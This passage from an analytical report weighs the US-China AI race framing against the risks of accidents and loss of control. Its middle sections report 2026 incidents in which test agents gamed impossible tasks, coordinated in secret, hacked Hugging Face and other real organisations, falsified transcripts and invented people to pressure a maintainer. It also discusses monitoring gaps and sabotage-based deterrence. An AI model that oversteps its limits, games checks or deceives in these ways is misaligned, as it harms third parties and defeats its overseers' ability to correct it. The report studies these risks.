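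China's refusal is a serious problem for Sacks and Nvidia. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government blocked most of them because it saw dependence as a danger. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence. As a result, the sales have given China less computing power than opponents feared. But if all the approved chips had arrived, they would have equalled nearly three quarters of Rhodium Group's low estimate of Huawei's output for 2027, and each H200 is more powerful than Huawei's current chips.

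Nvidia's claim that it needs the revenue has also weakened. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented computing could cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its newest chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, Nvidia will sell the chips that China does not get to other customers and be able to fund just as much research.

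The argument that dependence gives the United States control is stronger for countries with no chip industry to protect. Saudi Arabia and Indonesia have no domestic equivalent of Huawei, and they could quickly replace Nvidia only by turning to China, which has few chips to spare. The United States can therefore set terms for them that China would not accept for itself.

### Faults that appear only in wide use

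A developer also has more chances to find faults in a popular model. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests, a laboratory that tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing one. If users send it 100 million requests a day, it will give about 100 such answers in that time, and someone will probably complain.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that caused its GPT-4o model to flatter users and encourage bad decisions. The company's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Complaints spread within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. It could do so because people could see and report the fault, OpenAI controlled every copy, and most of the harm was slight.

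A larger audience helps a company find faults in its model, but the added benefit soon becomes small. If a fault causes an average of one bad answer per million requests, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one in three million requests. A company that grows from 100 million requests a day to a billion learns little more about that fault, but its model gives ten times as many bad answers each day until the fault is fixed.

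A large market share can also let a small mistake cause widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Flights stopped in several countries because so many organisations used the same product.

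Some faults do irreversible harm before anyone finds them. A developer cannot take back weights that thieves have copied, or instructions that have already helped someone make a dangerous virus. A model might also behave well whenever people are watching, in which case having more users would not reveal the problem. If a single failure could kill millions of people, a company cannot responsibly use its customers to discover how often it happens. Developers have to test for these faults before release, however large their market share.

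### Finding software flaws before attackers do

Wide access to strong models could also improve security by helping people who defend computer networks. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems searched open-source software for flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote repairs for 11.

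A software patch protects people only once it is installed. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used software framework, published a patch for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it, and from May attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so finding flaws faster may make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe for a while.

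Defenders therefore gain most if they get a strong model before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos preview to selected organisations so that they could search their software for flaws first. Their head start lasted about four months, until Zhipu claimed similar results for GLM-5.3. It may have lasted longer against actual attacks, because GLM-5.3 was weaker at carrying them out.

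Defenders got a head start because Anthropic had a lead and could choose who used Mythos. If it had sold Mythos to everyone in April, it would have had more customers, but defenders would have had no head start. The drawback of restricting access is that a small water company is less likely to get it than a bank. Wide access makes more sense once attackers have an equivalent model, because restricting Mythos no longer denies them its capabilities.

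Defenders can do much less in biology than in software, because they can't protect people by sending out an update. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and approving them took nearly a year.

### When a larger share of tokens adds control

Krishnan's proposed measure, the share of the world's tokens that each country's technology processes, can rise for very different reasons.

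| Why the American share rises | Can an American company stop misuse? |
|---|---|
| A bank in Jakarta replaces a Chinese model on its own servers with a hosted American one | Yes, if the company notices |
| The bank installs an American open-weight model instead | No |
| Existing customers of American models make more videos | No more than before |
| A Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Only if the data centre checks its customers and someone enforces the rules |

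The bank's move to a hosted model strengthens several of the mechanisms. The provider can watch for misuse, learn about faults from a new kind of customer and offer the bank early help with its software. If the bank installed an American open-weight model instead, it would add as many tokens to the American total but give the provider none of these powers. The Malaysian data centre raises the American share only if analysts credit tokens to the maker of the chips. It may also be helping to train a Chinese open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

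A country's share of tokens can also rise a lot without new customers. Suppose American and Chinese models each process 50 trillion tokens a day. If users of American models double their token use by making more videos, the American share rises from 50% to 67%, but American companies gain no influence over users of Chinese models.

A more useful figure would be the share of AI use that runs on models their providers monitor and can withdraw, and that independent experts have tested for dangerous abilities. Neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes this figure. Even if the share were high, a few companies would still make most of the decisions, because US federal testing before release is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would mostly be enforcing their own rules even if American models held the whole world market.

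## What the race framing leaves out about accidents and loss of control

A large market share may help an American company deal with customers who misuse its models, but it helps less when the company's own model acts against its instructions. Critics say talk of beating China distracts from this danger. Transformer quotes Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, who write that officials in Washington often ask them who is winning the AI race. They answer that "artificial intelligence is winning, and we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring".

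The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Developers cannot yet ensure that highly capable AI systems stay within their instructions.
2. This is true whichever country the developer comes from.
3. Building AI faster and running more of it increases exposure to such failures.
4. A country could therefore win on every industrial measure and still suffer the catastrophe.

The first step used to depend mostly on theory and laboratory experiments. In July 2026 three organisations found that AI agents in their own tests had acted without permission against real companies or people.

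### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents running on these models began communicating with each other and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had not enabled either in many of the training environments. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing its models' hacking skills on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

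The agents were in contact again the same day. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and traced the attack to its agents the next day. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data or its products.

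Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators took no payment and say they noted every important redaction.

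Many of the agents had impossible test tasks and looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the tests were scored. OpenAI's scoring program did not make the check that the agents were trying to satisfy, so the effort was pointless. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

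### Anthropic's three incidents and the British tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest cases dated from April.

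In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model obtained a security company's credentials this way and used them to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model compromised a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

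Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That reasonably describes how they began, but Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and it did not stop in any of them.

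The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. According to Scientific American, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to. AISI found no real-world harm, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

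| Who ran the tests | Runs or agents | How many took part in an attack or unsanctioned action | Time before the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tens of thousands | About 700 | About eight days after the break-in began |
| Anthropic | 141,006 | 6 | Three months or more for the earliest |
| AISI | 122 | 10 | Up to three days |

About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's runs went wrong, compared with one in 12 of AISI's. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and errors in some of its instructions made the task look impossible to solve by the intended route. The rate also varied by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong (21%), accounting for 17 of the 19 actions. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong (3%), accounting for the other two. None of these rates should be applied to ordinary use, but they show that a low rate in one setting does not guarantee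 a low rate in another.

### Whether loss of control is still speculative

Before July, even experts who took loss of control seriously treated it as a hypothesis. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, groups the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas.

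The incidents do not refute that judgement. Loss of control requires both that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and that people cannot reliably stop them. The agents met the first condition, but people stopped them after noticing what they were doing. The tests were also unusual, because the testers had asked the models to hack something and had switched off or reduced the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked what Claude did.

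However, people can only stop an agent they know about, and the delays were long. Monitoring also depends on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, apparently to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A company's safeguards for customers don't help if it leaves them off inside its own laboratory, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers. Companies also use internal models to help build the next generation, so a failure in one could affect later systems.

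The incidents illustrate two weaknesses in safety work that Bengio and colleagues had already described. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, they found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures, and that agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that they also found that models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic's models instead mistook real companies for part of a test. Both problems make a model's good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

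The law firm Lowenstein cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but says the risk is "no longer hypothetical". OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last one we get.

So the first step of the argument holds for the systems of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and expertise than almost any other developer, and neither could ensure that its agents stayed within bounds. The claim that much more capable systems would also escape correction is still a forecast, but a government could get proof of it only by waiting for the catastrophe to happen.

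### Whether a Chinese developer would be more dangerous

Every model that attacked someone in these incidents was American, so being built in the US is not a safeguard against such attacks. This doesn't mean American developers are more careless than Chinese ones, since the American developers have the most capable models and published what went wrong in these cases.

The causes OpenAI found have little to do with nationality. OpenAI mainly blames reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. For example, about a decade ago, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. In 2026, training rewarded some of OpenAI's agents for more elaborate cheating, and such cheating became more common during one training run. Chinese developers also train models by rewarding them for completing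 tasks, so they can expect the same problem.

OpenAI predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. This gives supporters of the race a good reply: even if American AI is dangerous, Chinese AI would be worse. After the attack, OpenAI could lock away the weights of the model responsible. If a Chinese company had already published the weights of a similar model, nobody could lock them away. The evidence that Chinese laboratories rush out their best models also suggests that they might test them less.

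Some people go further and treat a Chinese victory as the main danger. Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Treasury Secretary Bessent has said the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Someone who considers rule by Beijing almost as bad as human extinction could reasonably accept some extra risk of an accident to keep China from winning.

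The world usually faces catastrophic risk from American and Chinese AI developers at the same time. Suppose that over some period American developers have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and Chinese developers have an independent 10% chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If the United States wins most of the world market but Chinese laboratories carry on as before, the chance stays at 14.5%. It falls to 5% only if the American victory stops Chinese developers from building systems that could cause a catastrophe. If racing harder doubles the American risk and changes nothing in China, the total rises to 19%.

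These percentages are invented, but they illustrate what a supporter would have to show. Even if a Chinese developer would take less care, the American lead also has to prevent Chinese developers from building the dangerous system, or make them more careful when they do, without making American developers much less careful.

### How exposure grows with use

The third step can be written as a simple calculation:

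expected incidents = number of agent runs × serious incidents per run

If the number of runs grows tenfold while the rate of serious incidents halves, incidents rise fivefold. In Anthropic's tests, that would mean 30 runs with break-ins instead of six, out of about 1.4 million runs.

When use grows tenfold, developers have to cut the incident rate to a tenth to keep the number of incidents level. Google's token volume grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026. If incidents otherwise grew in proportion to tokens, Google would have had to cut the rate per token by about 86% that year to keep the number from rising.

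This model works reasonably well when incidents are fairly common, do similar damage and happen independently. For example, a company with millions of agents could use this year's rate of wrongly deleted files to estimate next year's losses, much as a car insurer does. The new runs also have to resemble the old ones. If most of the growth comes from agents that summarise meetings, applying the rate for agents that test computer security would greatly exaggerate the danger.

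The assumption of independence did not hold in the July incidents. About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, so counting 700 separate attacks would be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. AISI says that its 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, and that later agents reused accounts and material an earlier one had left behind. When agents can help one another, ten times as many agents could cause fewer than ten times as many incidents, but those incidents could be much worse.

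### When one event matters more than the count

The simple calculation is also misleading when a single event could do more damage than all the others combined. Suppose ordinary incidents cost $1 million each, and an expansion in AI use raises their number from 100 to 500 a year, adding $400 million in costs. If the same expansion adds one chance in 10,000 of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, it adds a further expected loss of $1 billion. An official who tracks only the number of incidents would miss this larger loss.

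For a catastrophe that people could not recover from, what matters is the chance that it happens at least once. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one. With 100 million runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10%. If the number of runs grows tenfold and the chance per run halves, the overall chance rises to about 39%. The increase is less than fivefold because some of the expected catastrophes would occur in futures that had already had one.

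The risk of a catastrophe is probably concentrated in a small number of runs. An American chatbot that translates menus in Jakarta adds to the US token total but barely changes the chance of losing control of AI. A laboratory's strongest unreleased model could be far more dangerous even if it processes very few tokens. The critics' third step should therefore separate ordinary accidents, which clearly increase with scale, from the worst ones, whose risk probably depends more on how capable the strongest models are and how much access and supervision they have.

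The speed of AI progress is a better reason than the race itself to worry about accidents and loss of control. OpenAI started a new set of tests three days after it had opened a security incident about the same system. AISI admits that it once considered open internet access an acceptable risk and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI sells nothing and has no Chinese competitor to beat, so the race cannot explain its mistake. Precautions would fall behind more often if capabilities grew faster, whether developers were hurrying because of China, their American competitors or their own curiosity.

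### Whether safeguards improve with use

Supporters of faster deployment can answer that the rate of incidents will fall by much more than half. Developers learn from failures, and wide use reveals faults that testers missed. Of the three models involved in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

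The other evidence is less encouraging. In AISI's tests, the highly capable Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common as a training run went on. Since the attack, the company has strengthened the isolation of its test systems, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning. It still had to stop work again in September after another agent got around a limit on internet access.

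Wide use of a company's released models also teaches it little about a model that only its own researchers use. A million more ChatGPT customers would not have shown OpenAI how its unreleased model behaved on impossible tasks. OpenAI learned that from its own tests, and it could have learned it with much less harm to Hugging Face if it had followed up on what one of its teams saw in May.

Researchers can work on preventing accidents and loss of control without waiting for more incidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, lists assessment of loss-of-control risk and secure testing infrastructure among its priorities. AISI is adopting monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test and will no longer allow internet access by default, and neither measure depends on American market share.

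### Faults that millions of systems share

Ordinary products usually fail one at a time, but copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a fault in one is a fault in all of them. Suppose a million businesses use a million different programs, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious hidden fault. About 1,000 businesses will have a problem, and the others can help them. If all million businesses instead use one model with the same chance of a fault, there is a 999-in-1,000 chance that none of them has a problem and a one-in-1,000 chance that they all have it at once. The average number of affected businesses is the same in both cases, but only the second can bring down a whole economy.

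A country that wins the largest possible share of the world market moves towards the second case. Its government could reduce the danger by encouraging banks, hospitals and power companies to keep a backup that does not depend on the same model. The leading supplier would lose some market share as a result.

Misuse adds to this, because someone who discovers how to make one copy misbehave can often do the same to the others.

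### Competing with China and still facing these risks

Jake Sullivan worked to keep the United States ahead in AI as President Biden's national security adviser, when the government restricted chip exports to China. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) describes dangers that both countries face. Terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or new biological weapons. Military AI could start or escalate a war by accident, as both sides leave themselves less time to decide. Automated trading could crash financial markets. In the longer term, a powerful AI system could pursue aims its creators never intended and threaten "grievous harm to humanity".

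Sullivan still wants the United States to compete and lead, but he thinks it would be "deeply irresponsible" for the two countries to race ahead without talking about the risks. He wrote this six months before the attack on Hugging Face, and he placed misaligned AI further in the future than the other dangers. He also points out that several competing private companies develop American AI, so an agreement between governments would have to cover them too.

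His list helps separate the risks a lead might reduce from those it would not. Better American AI could help defenders stop a terrorist's cyberattack. It would do much less to prevent a market crash caused by American trading systems, and being ahead of China would not correct a misaligned American model. If American forces adopted AI faster to stay ahead, the risk of accidental escalation could increase.

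The critics' fourth step, that industrial victory does not guarantee safety, follows from this, but it is a modest conclusion that many supporters of the race would accept. It does not show that industrial strength makes a catastrophe more likely, or that the United States would be safer if it fell behind. But it counts against Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead, because an accident in an American laboratory would matter just as much whichever country was ahead.

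### Alexandr Wang's two warnings

Alexandr Wang, who helped popularise the race framing, has since warned about loss of control. On 21 January 2025, while running Scale AI, he told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the new administration's interest in technology and willingness to hear from industry had encouraged him. The accompanying letter, published by Scale AI, claimed that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. Wang asked for more public money for computing and data, a larger AI workforce, government data that AI systems could use, and cheap energy.

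Several of these requests would have helped Scale AI, which sold data and AI services to the government. His fifth request was to "ensure safety without stifling innovation". He wanted the government to test frontier models for unforeseen risks and to develop standards for those tests. Safety was part of his plan from the beginning, but only as one of five steps towards victory. In *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (Wang, 2025), he told a House committee in April 2025 what the United States had to do to "stay ahead of China". Two months later he moved to Meta as chief AI officer.

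Wang posted a very different warning on 22 November 2026, just after Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and nobody had yet checked the proof. Wang wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was arriving, and that what humanity did in the next year would matter greatly. He found it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He also criticised others in the industry for lazily assuming that superintelligence was inevitable, and rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

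Wang has not said that he was wrong about China, and he can consistently want the United States to win and fear what it might build. But the danger he wrote about in 2025 was falling behind a rival, while the one he described in 2026 would remain even if that rival disappeared. This shift is useful to critics of the race framing, although one executive's change of mind is weak evidence about the technology itself.

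He also had an interest in defending Meta. In a second post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he praised the company for delaying its Muse model by months. He added that Mark Zuckerberg wants all labs to use the vast majority of their compute to serve people and customers rather than to work on recursive self-improvement. This would suit Meta, which has billions of users. It is also one of the few proposals in which high token volume could make AI safer, because chips that are serving customers are not available for building a more powerful model.

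An auditor could not tell from an ordinary token count whether a company was following such a rule. AI agents that write code and run experiments for their developer's next model also process tokens, so a company could report record volumes while automating its own research. The auditor would need to know how much of the company's compute went to customers, to training, and to agents working on the next model.

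## How the race framing affects China's response and the chances of cooperation

American speeches about winning the AI race could help start a race that wasn't happening, because Chinese officials hear them too. If those officials conclude that the United States wants to use AI to dominate China, they have a reason to pool their country's chips and develop AI faster. American officials would then see their warnings confirmed.

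### The self-fulfilling argument

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of an AI race and of describing AI development as one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. They also looked for other descriptions of the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage countries to collaborate.

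Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies actually racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing each other.

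This claim is narrower than the word "fiction" suggests. It is only that Beijing isn't racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance, which is compatible with China competing hard in AI. Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were in such a race, but they warn that it may feel compelled to join one if the American story takes hold. These critics are not fully independent of one another, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's account of past lobbying for the race.

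### Evidence that American talk changes Chinese policy

To show that the race framing influences Chinese decisions, a critic would need to find a decision that followed an American statement, show that officials gave the statement as a reason, and rule out better explanations. Few cases come close to meeting all three conditions.

The best example concerns chips. After Commerce Secretary Lutnick's July 2025 remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese officials had found it insulting and that regulators had moved to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. The regulators also had security concerns and wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so they might have discouraged purchases anyway. Turning away from American chips is also different from racing to AGI, and in the short run it probably slows Chinese developers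 down.

China's public reaction to the AI Action Plan looked more like a bid for diplomatic influence than a sprint. Three days after the White House published the plan, Premier Li Qiang warned a conference in Shanghai that AI could end up controlled by a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. His government released its own plan for global AI governance the same day. The conference takes place every July, so officials had probably prepared most of this before they saw the American plan. The domestic plan that followed in August was about putting AI to use.

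*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* refers to two other Chinese steps that are more consistent with a race. Bank of China announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI, and the authorities told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The bank's announcement came in January 2025, within days of Trump unveiling Stargate, a $500 billion American data centre project. But a bank is unlikely to plan spending on that scale in a few days, so Stargate may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the plan itself.

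The framing's effect on American policy is much easier to show. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that it has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home, and cites a Senate hearing at which both the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell talked about beating China. Lawfare quotes Defence Secretary Hegseth accepting the risks of "imperfect alignment" in his case for speed in military AI. A Chinese general who read that would have reason to expect American forces to deploy AI before it was reliable, and might decide that his own forces could not wait for reliable AI either.

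### Rivalry under any other name

The United States and China would be rivals even without the race framing. They disagree about Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that both countries want. Each plans for a possible war with the other, and AI is useful to both militaries. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced goal of leading the world in AI.

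Governments' actions may also matter more than their rhetoric. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and China's responses lead to harsher measures on both sides, and a cornered China looks for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. According to Phenomenal World, the Biden-era chip restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. Even without any speeches about winning, Chinese companies would still have needed another source of chips after the 2022 controls.

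The Trump administration offers a rough test of how China responds when American rhetoric and policy differ. The administration talked constantly about the race while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues count those sales as evidence that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Yet Beijing kept most of the chips out, still unconvinced after one friendlier decision that it was safe to depend on an American supplier.

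There is little evidence that rhetoric alone has pushed China into a race for superintelligence. But it is plausible that talk of a race helps American officials justify export controls and hasty deployment, and that China responds to those.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears losing the race can speed up its own AI development or try to stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the second option. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned Congress about China in 2021. About six weeks before the paper came out, Alexandr Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

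If the United States had AI systems build a superintelligence and could control it, China would be at America's mercy. If nobody could control it, China would still be in danger. Beijing would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, and Washington would have the same reason if the positions were reversed. When both governments understand this, neither has much to gain from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

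An attacker would probably begin with espionage, such as breaking into a company's internal messages. It could then secretly sabotage a training run, perhaps through an insider who tampers with the data, so that the model performs poorly and its developers blame ordinary bugs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. Building a data centre underground to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars.

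Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the situation of the two countries, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. They recommend that the two governments tell each other which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections could show that a data centre serves only ordinary customers. The inspector might be an AI system that examines the code on site and reports only whether the operator is keeping to the rules.

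They prefer this to a voluntary halt, which they think countries would break because nobody could verify it. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites would easily spot it and China would respond. They fear that racing would impair leaders' judgement. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI.

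### Why sabotage might not deter

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that each side would need to see what the other was doing and be able to stop it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's leaders did not know how much their agents were communicating, so a foreign intelligence service would have had to notice something they had missed.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but a company can automate AI research in the same building and on the same chips that it uses to run a chatbot. American laboratories now say that their models help build the next ones, but there is no public evidence that China has sabotaged any of these laboratories in response. Perhaps Beijing thinks they are still far from superintelligence, doesn't believe sabotage would work, or has sabotaged them without anyone noticing. Only the first and last explanations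 are compatible with MAIM.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists precedents for sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's atomic research and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. But none of those countries could have answered with a nuclear strike on the attacker's cities. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, even though China did not test a bomb until 1964. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, since President Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

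*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sees some merit in deterrence because it slows both sides. But if sabotage became normal, companies would protect themselves against it. The paper warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and spies, deterrence would depend on the threat of a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence does not apply to AGI at all. Neither side could win a nuclear war, but the first to build AGI might win everything, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. The article calls this the "suicide region", where both governments know the technology is dangerous but fear each other more. It disagrees with MAIM over whether a country could finish its system before a rival could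 sabotage it. If it could, fear of sabotage would give it another reason to hurry.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as supporters of a race already do, that the first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. It argues that anyone who holds both assumptions should not want to race.

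The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not realise what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is unlikely to work for something that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

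If the project survives, its owners still have to control the system it produces. A system able to defeat every army in the world would be just as dangerous to the country that built it if they lost control of it. It could gain that large a lead only by improving extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

Even an obedient system would give enormous power to the few people in charge of it, and they could use it against their own government as well as China. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a secret, hurried American project would probably destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

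They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. These are the payoffs in their illustration:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a country does best by racing while the other holds back. Here, doing that would get it 2 instead of 10, because racing is very dangerous even for the winner.

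The payoffs also determine how much trust is needed. Let *p* be the chance, in Washington's view, that China will hold back. The United States can expect 10*p* if it holds back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%.

Race rhetoric could do harm in two ways, though the numbers here are only illustrative. An official who hears every day that China is racing may put *p* at 5%, and will then choose to race. Rhetoric can also make being left behind seem worse, as with Bessent's statement that "nothing else would matter" if China won. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, the United States needs to be at least 58% sure that China will hold back before it does the same. Greater enmity has a similar effect in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

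Katzke and Futerman think that inspections would not have to be perfect, because the original version requires so little trust. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell the weapon from similar civilian technology, and when the technology has not spread through the whole economy. They admit that AI in general meets neither condition, but they expect a superintelligence project to be easier to recognise because it would need the very largest data centres.

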